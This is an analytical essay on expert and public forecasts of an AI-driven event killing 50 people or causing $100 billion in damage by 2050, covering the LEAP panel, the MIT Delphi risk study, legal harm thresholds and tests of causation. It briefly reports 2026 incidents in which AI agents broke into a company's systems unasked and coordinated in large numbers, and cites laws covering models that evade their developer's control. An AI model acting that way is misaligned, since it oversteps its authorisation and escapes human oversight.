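The panel already had good reason to worry about AI and hacking. Anthropic's espionage case was six months old, and the company had also announced that it would hold back its Mythos model. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* cites that decision as a reason to take the threat of mass outages seriously. In Wave 9, panelists who expected early government restrictions on AI releases took it as evidence that models had already become dangerous. On 2 June, while the survey was still open, a US executive order set up a channel for infrastructure operators to work with the government and AI companies to fix vulnerabilities before attackers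 exploited them, as S&P Global reports.

The summer's incidents added evidence that agents will break into real systems when nobody has asked them to, and that hundreds of them can work together. Their ability to work together is directly relevant to GovAI's analysis of the power grid, in which the main obstacle to a $100 billion attack is coordinating operations against many targets. However, the agents in July were attacking one technology company, and damaging physical equipment at dozens of sites would be much harder.

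The more the incidents surprised a forecaster, the more she should raise her estimate. In the earlier example, the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 6.5%. If she thinks such break-ins were twice as likely in the 6.5% case, she should now give that case a two-thirds chance, and her estimate for 2050 should rise from 51% to 61%. Someone who had expected agents to behave this way would change her estimate much less. The incidents also prompted precautions, including OpenAI's decision to pause training of its most advanced models, and these could lower the risk if they last.

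On balance, the incidents support raising the estimate by perhaps a few percentage points. Most of the increase is for cyberattacks in the next several years, because the break-ins provide little new information about targeting errors, transport accidents or faulty models in power stations.

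## Why others put the probability lower

The public's 35% implies an average yearly risk of 1.7%, less than half the 3.9% implied by the experts' 62%. Many experts may have estimated a risk that low. If they disagreed about harm as much as they did about the Millennium Prize question, about one in four gave a lower probability than the typical member of the public.

### The public's estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't include the public's reasons. Optimism about AI is unlikely to be one of them, since the public was the least hopeful of the three groups about AI's effect on the United States.

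Slower expected progress is a better explanation, but it probably accounts for less than half of the gap. In Wave 8, the public expected AI that can do eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts did. Someone who accepted the experts' yearly risk of 3.9% but expected no risk for the next seven years would still put the probability by 2050 at 50%. The public also doesn't always expect slower change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) includes a question on when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The public's median was 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'.

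The public may also have had fewer kinds of disaster in mind. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in the 1990s that people tend to give an event a higher probability once someone lists the ways it could happen. In the earlier table of illustrative risks, infrastructure errors and cyberattacks alone produce a 39% chance by 2050. Someone who thought about blackouts and hackers, but not ferries or air-defence systems, could give an answer close to the public's.

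Some people may have misread the question. The earlier LEAP question that titotal criticised asked what share of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030, which is easy to confuse with the probability of rapid progress. The harm question looks simpler, but a person who took "AI-driven" to mean a machine acting on its own would leave out most of the routes to harm that panelists had in mind.

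Recruitment is a weaker explanation. Worried experts may have been more eager to join the panel, but the superforecasters qualified mostly by predicting geopolitical events, and their median is even higher than the experts'.

The public's forecasting record is a reason to give its estimate less weight. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, though both underestimated AI progress. The questions were short-term and the public sample was a different one, so the comparison doesn't settle who is right about 2050.

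A median also doesn't show whether forecasters expect few disasters or expect disasters but doubt that anyone will blame AI for them.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous

One argument for a lower probability is that organisations are slow to use AI where mistakes can kill. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They give no probabilities, and in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they reject other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction.

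"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the economy a great deal but took decades. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to use the product. An AI company can release a better model overnight, but a railway that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Since most harm comes from use, a sudden jump in what models can do needn't cause a sudden jump in accidents.

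Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim that AI adoption is slow in safety-critical fields partly on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because companies couldn't let them learn by crashing. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique by oliviahelens, accepts that adoption is slow in these fields but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay understates AI's impact.

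Narayanan and Kapoor favor methods that safety engineers already use, such as fail-safes that return a faulty system to a safe state and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Their argument doesn't depend on a person approving every decision. They expect that person to end up approving decisions without properly checking them, or the company to lose business to a less careful rival.

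Narayanan and Kapoor use a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to explain why adoption is slow. But the case also shows how caution can fail, because hospitals were already using the tool when it failed. Epic, which makes hospital software, built the tool, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been relying on diagnoses doctors had already made.

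Slow adoption is also a stronger reason to lower the estimate for 2035 than the one for 2050, because a technology that takes 20 years to reach power stations and signalling networks would still reach them before 2050. If the yearly risk rises in a straight line from zero in mid-2026 as more organisations adopt AI, and the chance by the end of 2050 is still 62%, then the chance by the end of 2035 would be only 14%, compared with the 31% implied by the experts' answers.

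Criminals and armies may not be slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They think hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk. Their original essay excludes military AI on the grounds that it involves classified systems and needs a separate analysis.

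Armed forces already appear to act on AI output in dangerous situations. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* cites a report that armed US troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship, with military planes in the air, because of inaccurate information from a chatbot. The account is second-hand, and a human check did catch the mistake, but only at the last second.

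That leaves infrastructure errors and transport accidents as the two routes that slow adoption should affect most. Removing both from the table of illustrative risks would lower the total for 2050 from 61% to 43%. The remaining risk would also have to fall by about a quarter for the total to reach the public's 35%.

### Rules that follow smaller accidents

Regulation could provide that further cut if smaller accidents come first and governments learn from them. If nine in ten serious AI accidents kill fewer than 50 people, the first has a 90% chance of being a warning rather than a major harm event. Even if governments need three warnings before they act, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that they will get all three before a major harm event.

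An article in Quartz cites good precedents in food safety rules and in the decades of crash investigations that made commercial flying very safe. Narayanan and Kapoor add the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices fell suddenly. Automated trading seems to have played a part, and the crash led to new limits on trading.

Self-driving cars are probably the best example of a regulator acting before an AI system causes many deaths. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, without waiting for a death, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on its robotaxis the following year.

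Narayanan and Kapoor include fire safety in the US garment industry among the problems that regulation eventually fixed. But the industry's best-known reforms came after the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire killed 146 people in 1911. If AI regulation follows the same path, the disaster that prompts it will itself be a major harm event.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the LEAP panelists who expected warnings to bring protective rules were discussing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. An accident that killed 50 people would be an early warning of such a catastrophe. For the harm question, the warning has to come from a smaller event, so the same reasoning is much weaker. Casper takes a similar view in the Harvard Gazette, saying he hopes his team's study will help prevent an attack or, failing that, stop it from happening "a second or third time".

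Warnings also work best when the cause is obvious. After a transport accident, investigators can usually trace the fault, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. A model that gives slightly wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals may resemble social media more than a transport accident.

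The 2026 agent incidents are an early test, since they alarmed policymakers without killing anyone. In June, before the incidents became public, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* said federal efforts to regulate the safety of the most advanced models had "thus far yielded no wins". A draft bill in Congress would have required regular independent audits but blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years. Illinois had already passed its own audit law.

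The response since then has been quick but mostly weak. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a blog post that calls the alarm overdone, lists a voluntary accord with no enforcement mechanism, a federal investigation, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a new Senate bill. None of these is a binding safety rule. Legislation often takes years, so it is too early to say that the warnings have failed, but for now they justify only a modest reduction in the estimate for 2035.

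### The cost of past digital failures

No past cyberattack or software failure seems to have come close to $100 billion in damage. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The US and British governments blame the Russian military for it, and a White House assessment reported by Wired put the damage at more than $10 billion. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total was higher. Neither event would have counted in LEAP, whatever the damage, because AI didn't cause them.

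The panel's own cybercrime forecasts make $100 billion look like a high threshold for a single event. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI in all of 2031 to total $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These totals exclude unreported losses and much of the damage abroad.

Defenders deserve some of the credit for the record so far. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that earlier computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and that companies responded with better updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that search for flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that attackers had the advantage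 for a time, and that governments have done little to strengthen vulnerable services.

Failed predictions about AI may not justify a lower probability, because people have missed some harms as well as predicted others that didn't happen. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which hasn't happened, but that the harm chatbots do by flattering vulnerable users took most observers by surprise.

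The absence of a $100 billion failure is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, because businesses have depended on the internet for only about 30 years. Even if the risk had been 3.9% a year throughout, there would have been a 30% chance of no such event.

The largest loss so far is also a poor guide to the largest possible loss. Suppose one digital failure per decade costs at least $10 billion, and one in ten of those costs at least $100 billion. The chance of a failure that large is then 1% a year, or 22% by the end of 2050. If half of these larger failures are AI-driven, the chance of at least one AI-driven failure by then is about 12%. These rates are guesses, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests improving them by having the US government require insurers to price severe AI scenarios, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

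Past costs, though, are evidence only about the damage threshold, not the threshold of 50 deaths. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people by 2050 and, independently, a 15% chance of one that causes $100 billion in damage. Her estimate for at least one of these is 62%. If she concludes from past costs that $100 billion in damage is impossible, her estimate falls only to 55%. To match the public's lower estimate, she would also need a reason to expect fewer deaths or to doubt that investigators would trace them to AI.

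## A Delphi study with higher probabilities for 2030

Another large survey of AI experts produced much higher probabilities than LEAP, for a shorter forecast period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. On average, the experts gave 18 of those risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The researchers work at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

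The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds. They see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for famous experts to sway the others, and the repeated rounds let people correct misunderstandings.

### How the researchers chose and questioned the experts

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the group's earlier answers, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments.

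The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or through nominations by other participants, and 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel, around 40%, presumably came through a public sign-up form or the researchers' professional networks. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance or safety research, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Most panelists had both. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers at large companies. Only nine panelists said they worked for a frontier AI company.

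Experts estimated probabilities only for the risks they said they knew about, on average about eight of the 24. The number who claimed expertise in a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency.

The list of risks comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups. Some groups are kinds of harm, such as fraud, discrimination and job losses. Others are conditions that make harm more likely, such as competition between AI developers or weak regulation. The list also includes the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient.

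### Five levels of harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech lists definitions for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
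| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the instructions were to use the highest level that applied. A total surveillance state would therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

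The financial scale has a gap between severe and catastrophic, and a loss of $50 billion falls into it. The researchers originally started the top level at $10 billion but raised it after pilot tests, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

Experts answered under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

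### The results

"Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" had the highest chances of catastrophe. The first covers AI abilities, such as deception, hacking or weapon design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system acting against its users' wishes. The second covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for six of the risks. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land.

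| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual also included false information (12.8%) and governance failure (about 14%). With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%: the first four in the table, and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

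These numbers are easy to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but the 21% also covers catastrophes in which no one dies. The University of Queensland (2026) more accurately presented a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives. MIT's web page *AI Priority Risk View* labels its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but the experts spread their points over all five levels, so 21.5% is an average probability and not a share of the panel.

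### How large the conflict with LEAP is

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely it was that at least one of the risks would cause a catastrophe. They warn against inferring a high figure from their results, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Simple arithmetic on their results still gives a range for that probability.

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Using the higher published figures for the eight business-as-usual risks given above raises it to 92%. If the other catastrophes happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, the largest risk, the chance would be 21.5%.

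The risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition and governance failure would mostly cause harm through other risks on the list, and one expert described governance failure as "a direct cause of other harms". But the risks are unlikely to overlap completely, since data centres could damage the environment without any AI system having dangerous capabilities.

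Partial overlap would put the answer in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that safeguards fail for all 18 risks, and that each risk then has a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall, as before, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44%.

Answers from LEAP's experts imply about a 16% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2031. The Delphi study's five-year period ends earlier, in September 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, LEAP's figure for that date would be about 12%. Even with complete overlap, the Delphi figure is nearly twice as high.

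The definitions make this more surprising. Both surveys set the damage threshold at $100 billion, but the Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times LEAP's. An event that killed 50 people would be only "substantial" on the Delphi scale. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines a risk's average severity as the mean of the five levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by probability. For dangerous capabilities, this average was 3.49. With that average and 21.5% on level 5, the experts must have put at least about 64% on harm that was substantial or worse (the minimum applies if the rest went to levels 2 and 4). The Delphi panel would probably have given an event that killed 50 people a probability well above 21.5%, though 64% is not an estimate of LEAP's event, because the substantial level starts at a single casualty.

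### Harms that LEAP's question leaves out

Part of the difference comes from what each survey counts. LEAP's question covered an event that causes deaths or damage. The Delphi study also counted lost rights and freedoms, and harm that accumulates over five years. Its definition of environmental harm, for example, covers the energy that data centres use and the materials and emissions behind AI hardware. These could do great damage without causing any single event that LEAP would count.

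Some experts' comments show that they added up losses over the whole period. One wrote that AI financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which is $100 billion divided by five. Another objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be catastrophic by the study's definition, even while society as a whole flourished.

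LEAP's own cybercrime forecasts show how much this reading matters. If AI progress is slow, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation for the missing years gives a total of about $171 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI played a part in 60% of those losses, the AI-related losses would pass $100 billion and count as a catastrophe on the cumulative reading, even though they might not include a single major harm event.

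Most experts can't have reasoned this way about cyberattacks and fraud, or they would have treated a catastrophe as nearly certain. But a minority who did could have raised the average a good deal. If one expert in eight gave cyberattacks an 80% chance of catastrophic harm because of cumulative losses, and the other seven averaged about 13%, the overall average would be 21%.

Each expert gave a single set of points covering all ten areas, so the published numbers can't show how much of each probability comes from deaths, money or lost freedoms. The paper prints only three to five comments for each risk, which show that some experts added up losses but not how many did.

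### Means and medians

LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 50% and 82%. The mean is 21% but the median is 9%.

The Delphi answers were probably distributed similarly. Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and their confidence intervals give a rough idea of the spread. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval around the mean runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If all 120 people who claimed expertise answered, the standard deviation of their answers was about 26 points (2.4 × √120).

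When the standard deviation is larger than the mean on a scale that can't go below zero, usually many answers were close to zero and a few were very high. If the answers follow a beta distribution, a common model for values between 0% and 100%, the median is about 9%. With only 80 answers, the same interval would imply less disagreement and a median of about 14%.

Either figure is close to LEAP's 12% for the same date, so this explanation could account for much of the gap between LEAP and the largest single risk. The estimates would still conflict, because LEAP's 12% covers every route to a major harm event and the Delphi figure covers only one of 24 risks. This explanation is also the easiest to test, because the researchers have put their data online and anyone can calculate the medians from the experts' individual answers.

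### Rating one risk at a time

Tversky and Koehler found that people see an event as more likely once someone lists the ways it could happen. This applies strongly here, because the Delphi panelists considered 24 risks separately and did not have to check that their answers were consistent. Eighteen risks that each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 give an expected 1.8 catastrophes, however much the risks overlap. The experts might have lowered some of their estimates if they had seen that total.

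The answer format may also have raised the numbers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed categories tend towards giving each an equal share. With five levels, an equal share is 20%, close to the highest figures in the study. A person with no firm opinion who moved only partway from 20% towards zero would still give a catastrophe a high probability.

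The results for the least alarming risks fit this pattern. Even with mitigations, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for toxic content and for the mistreatment of sentient AI. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk of mistreatment was "nothing", and others found it hard to apply the severity scale to AI systems. It would be surprising if careful forecasters thought that each of the 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of causing a global disaster within five years, though the broad definition of catastrophe makes this less surprising.

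If the individual answers show that experts often chose round numbers such as 5%, 10% or 20%, that would be a hint that the format influenced them. A proper test would need a new survey, in which researchers could ask half of a panel about each risk and the other half about the chance of any catastrophe.

### Different experts and different assumptions

Almost everyone on the Delphi panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, whereas LEAP's experts include many economists and computer scientists who haven't. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists would struggle to distinguish 24 technical risks. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they study. LEAP weights its answers to make its panel more representative. The Delphi researchers didn't, but they suggest it for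 later studies.

They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. That pattern didn't hold for LEAP's harm question, where superforecasters gave the higher median, so it is weak evidence that a different panel would have given much lower answers. The public data might show whether academics, officials and company staff answered differently, but not how the 663 invitees who didn't complete the survey would have answered.

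The timing of the surveys doesn't explain the gap. LEAP's experts answered six months after the Delphi study ended, when they had seen more evidence of what AI could do in cyberattacks, and still gave lower probabilities.

The difference in scenarios probably matters more. The Delphi study's highest figures are for a scenario with no new measures against AI risks, but LEAP's forecasters were apparently free to expect new laws and better safeguards. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls to 12%, the same as LEAP's figure for September 2030. The same experts answered under both scenarios, so the published results show the effect of this assumption directly. It is less clear how to apply it, because the researchers deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, and some experts may have imagined strict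 regulation while others imagined a few voluntary commitments.

If the yearly risk from dangerous capabilities stayed the same after 2030, the Delphi results would roughly imply a 37% chance of a catastrophe between June 2026 and the end of 2035 under business as usual, and a 22% chance with mitigations. The 31% implied by LEAP's experts lies between these figures. The Delphi figures leave out the other 23 risks, which makes them too low as estimates of a major harm event, but they also count lost freedoms and five-year totals, which makes them too high. They are therefore a weak reason to raise or lower the 31% estimate.

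## What counts as harm caused by AI

LEAP's thresholds of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage make one death equivalent to $2 billion. Lawmakers and other forecasters have paired similar numbers of deaths with much lower damage thresholds. They also use different tests of whether AI caused an event, and a major AI-driven harm event has already happened by the loosest test.

### Thresholds in laws and other forecasts

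California's SB 53, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

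New York made a similar change. The first version of its RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered harm to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds. The new version takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

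Two forecasting websites have asked similar questions. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million and adds it to the other damage, so an accident with 40 deaths and $600 million in losses would qualify. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* keeps deaths and damage separate, as LEAP does.

| Definition | People harmed | Damage | Damage per person |
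|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Original RAISE Act | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Manifold and Metaculus | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

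The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $14 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The ratios of dollars per death in the laws and on the two websites are close to that figure, but LEAP's ratio is more than 140 times as high.

California's law is much narrower than LEAP's question in another way. Its thresholds apply only when a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, does one of three things:

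- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's statute requires both one of these kinds of conduct and casualties or damage above a threshold, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them together as if any one were enough. Suppose a small AI model forecasts electricity demand incorrectly and the resulting blackout kills 60 people. LEAP's forecasters would probably count this as harm caused by AI, since errors in infrastructure were one of the two routes they named most often, but it would fall outside California's definition.

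What counts as harm also depends on whether "damage" includes falls in share prices. The New York State Senate bill excludes losses in the value of shares, and Manifold generally excludes stock market swings. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement. If share prices counted, that loss alone would have reached LEAP's damage threshold more than three years before the survey.

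### How often events reach each threshold

Accidents that kill 50 people are common. About 15 airliner crashes did so between 2018 and 2025, with at least one every year. Fires, boat and bus accidents, and building collapses add many more. In 2025, a hotel fire in Turkey, a nightclub fire in North Macedonia, a roof collapse in the Dominican Republic and an apartment fire in Hong Kong each killed more than 50 people.

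Events that cost $100 billion or more are rare, and apart from wars and pandemics, most are natural disasters. Widely used estimates put the damage from Hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian and Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami above that level, which works out to about one such disaster every five years since 2005. Industrial accidents almost never cost that much. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP about $65 billion. Chernobyl is the clearest exception, as Belarus alone estimated its losses at $235 billion over 30 years.

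As a rough calculation, suppose that 20 accidents a year kill at least 50 people each, that one event every five years costs $100 billion, and that AI drives one in a thousand of each. The chance of at least one AI-driven event by the end of 2050 would then be 39% for the deadly accidents and 0.5% for the costly events. The real gap is probably smaller, because a software fault, unlike a fire, can reach millions of machines at once. Even so, the panel's 62% is probably in large part a forecast about deaths.

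The damage threshold would be much easier to meet at $1 billion. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure each caused several times that much damage. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, cost its owner around $3 billion.

Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 75% for an event before 2032, while the forecasts of LEAP's experts imply 16% for the same date. The Metaculus question has a lower threshold for damage, but it has a higher threshold for deaths and covers only malfunctions. The damage threshold is therefore the main difference in wording that could explain the higher forecast, and it could explain the whole gap. For example, if one digital failure a year costs $1 billion and AI causes a fifth of these failures, the chance of at least one caused by AI between June 2026 and the end of 2031 is 71%.

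Manifold users also put the chance at 71%, by the end of 2030. But they bet with play money, and only 135 people had answered the Metaculus question. Both forecasts predate LEAP's survey. The forecasts are better evidence that the damage threshold affects the estimates than that LEAP's experts are too optimistic.

### Tests of causation

Under SB 53, the test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The model can be one of several causes, as long as its part wasn't trivial. Manifold uses a stricter standard, which lawyers call a but-for test, and counts only incidents that would not have happened without AI.

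Two hospital cases show how the tests can differ, although neither is known to have involved AI. In 2020, ransomware disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway, so the attack did not meet the but-for test. In 2024, ransomware hit a company that tests blood for London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a test result was one of several factors in a patient's death. This finding meets a contribution test, but it doesn't show that the patient would otherwise have lived.

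A but-for test can also include harm that most people would not call AI-driven. If a chatbot recommends a ferry trip and the ferry sinks, the test counts the deaths of passengers who followed the advice, because they would have lived without it.

Courts require a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm to justify holding somebody responsible. The original RAISE Act included a version of this test for harm done by another person. It counted such harm only if the AI developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in causing it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this standard narrower than California's.

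Laws define harm caused by AI to establish what a developer must do or be held responsible for. A forecaster only needs to know whether an event counts, and could count harm as caused by AI even if no company deserves blame.

LEAP's phrase "AI-driven" suggests that AI must be an important cause, but not how important. The Forecasting Research Institute summary specifies the thresholds and the deadline but gives no test of causation. It also loosely describes the much larger catastrophe in another question as both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related". The routes to harm that forecasters named include AI-assisted military systems and people deliberately using AI as a weapon, so many panelists must have thought an event could count even if a human decided to do harm.

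The panelists disagreed about AI's causal role in global catastrophes. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every way a disaster could happen that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected this and thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial.

Under a contribution test, the entanglement argument would raise the forecast towards 100%. If most airlines, ferry companies and hospitals rely on AI by 2040, it will play some part in most of their accidents, even in years when it prevents more deaths than it causes. An AI system that cut fatal crashes from two a year to one could still be a cause of the remaining crash. LEAP's question includes such crashes without subtracting the ones AI prevents.

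### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 189 and 157 people, so either crash alone would pass LEAP's threshold for deaths. The aircraft's flight-control program, MCAS, relied on a single sensor. When that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

Causation is fairly easy to establish here, since the crashes very probably wouldn't have happened without MCAS. Boeing could also have prevented them with a different design, and it later changed the software to compare two sensors. Mistakes by pilots and maintenance staff also contributed, but Boeing could have foreseen them.

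It is hard to say whether MCAS was AI. It followed rules that engineers had written and learned nothing from data. The EU's AI Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and Manifold excludes traditional software bugs and simple models built for one purpose. SB 53's computing-power threshold would exclude almost any flight-control program.

But the AI Incident Database, the collection Hoffmann used, includes the crashes. A panelist with an equally broad definition of AI would count two major AI-driven harm events within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019. Most people would probably count them too if a learned model had adjusted the nose instead of MCAS's fixed rules.

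Future systems will often combine learned models with ordinary software. A ship might use a learned model to recognise other vessels and ordinary software to choose its course. After a collision, investigators would have to work out which part failed. Even if the learned model was at fault, Manifold might not count the collision, because it excludes simple, narrow models.

### AI-assisted targeting

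Israel's military has reportedly used AI systems called Lavender and the Gospel to choose targets in Gaza. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

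These reports describe a long campaign, but LEAP's question is about a single event. One possible example is the air strike that killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israeli officers had used an AI tool in October 2023 to analyse phone calls and estimate where he was hiding. The strike also killed more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties.

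If this account is correct, AI contributed to an event that killed more than twice as many people as LEAP requires. It is less clear whether the deaths would have happened without AI. Officers might have found Biari some other way, perhaps on a day when fewer civilians were nearby. They also chose the weapons and decided how many civilian deaths to accept, which makes it hard to call the tool the main cause. But they were using it for the purpose its developers intended, so the result was foreseeable.

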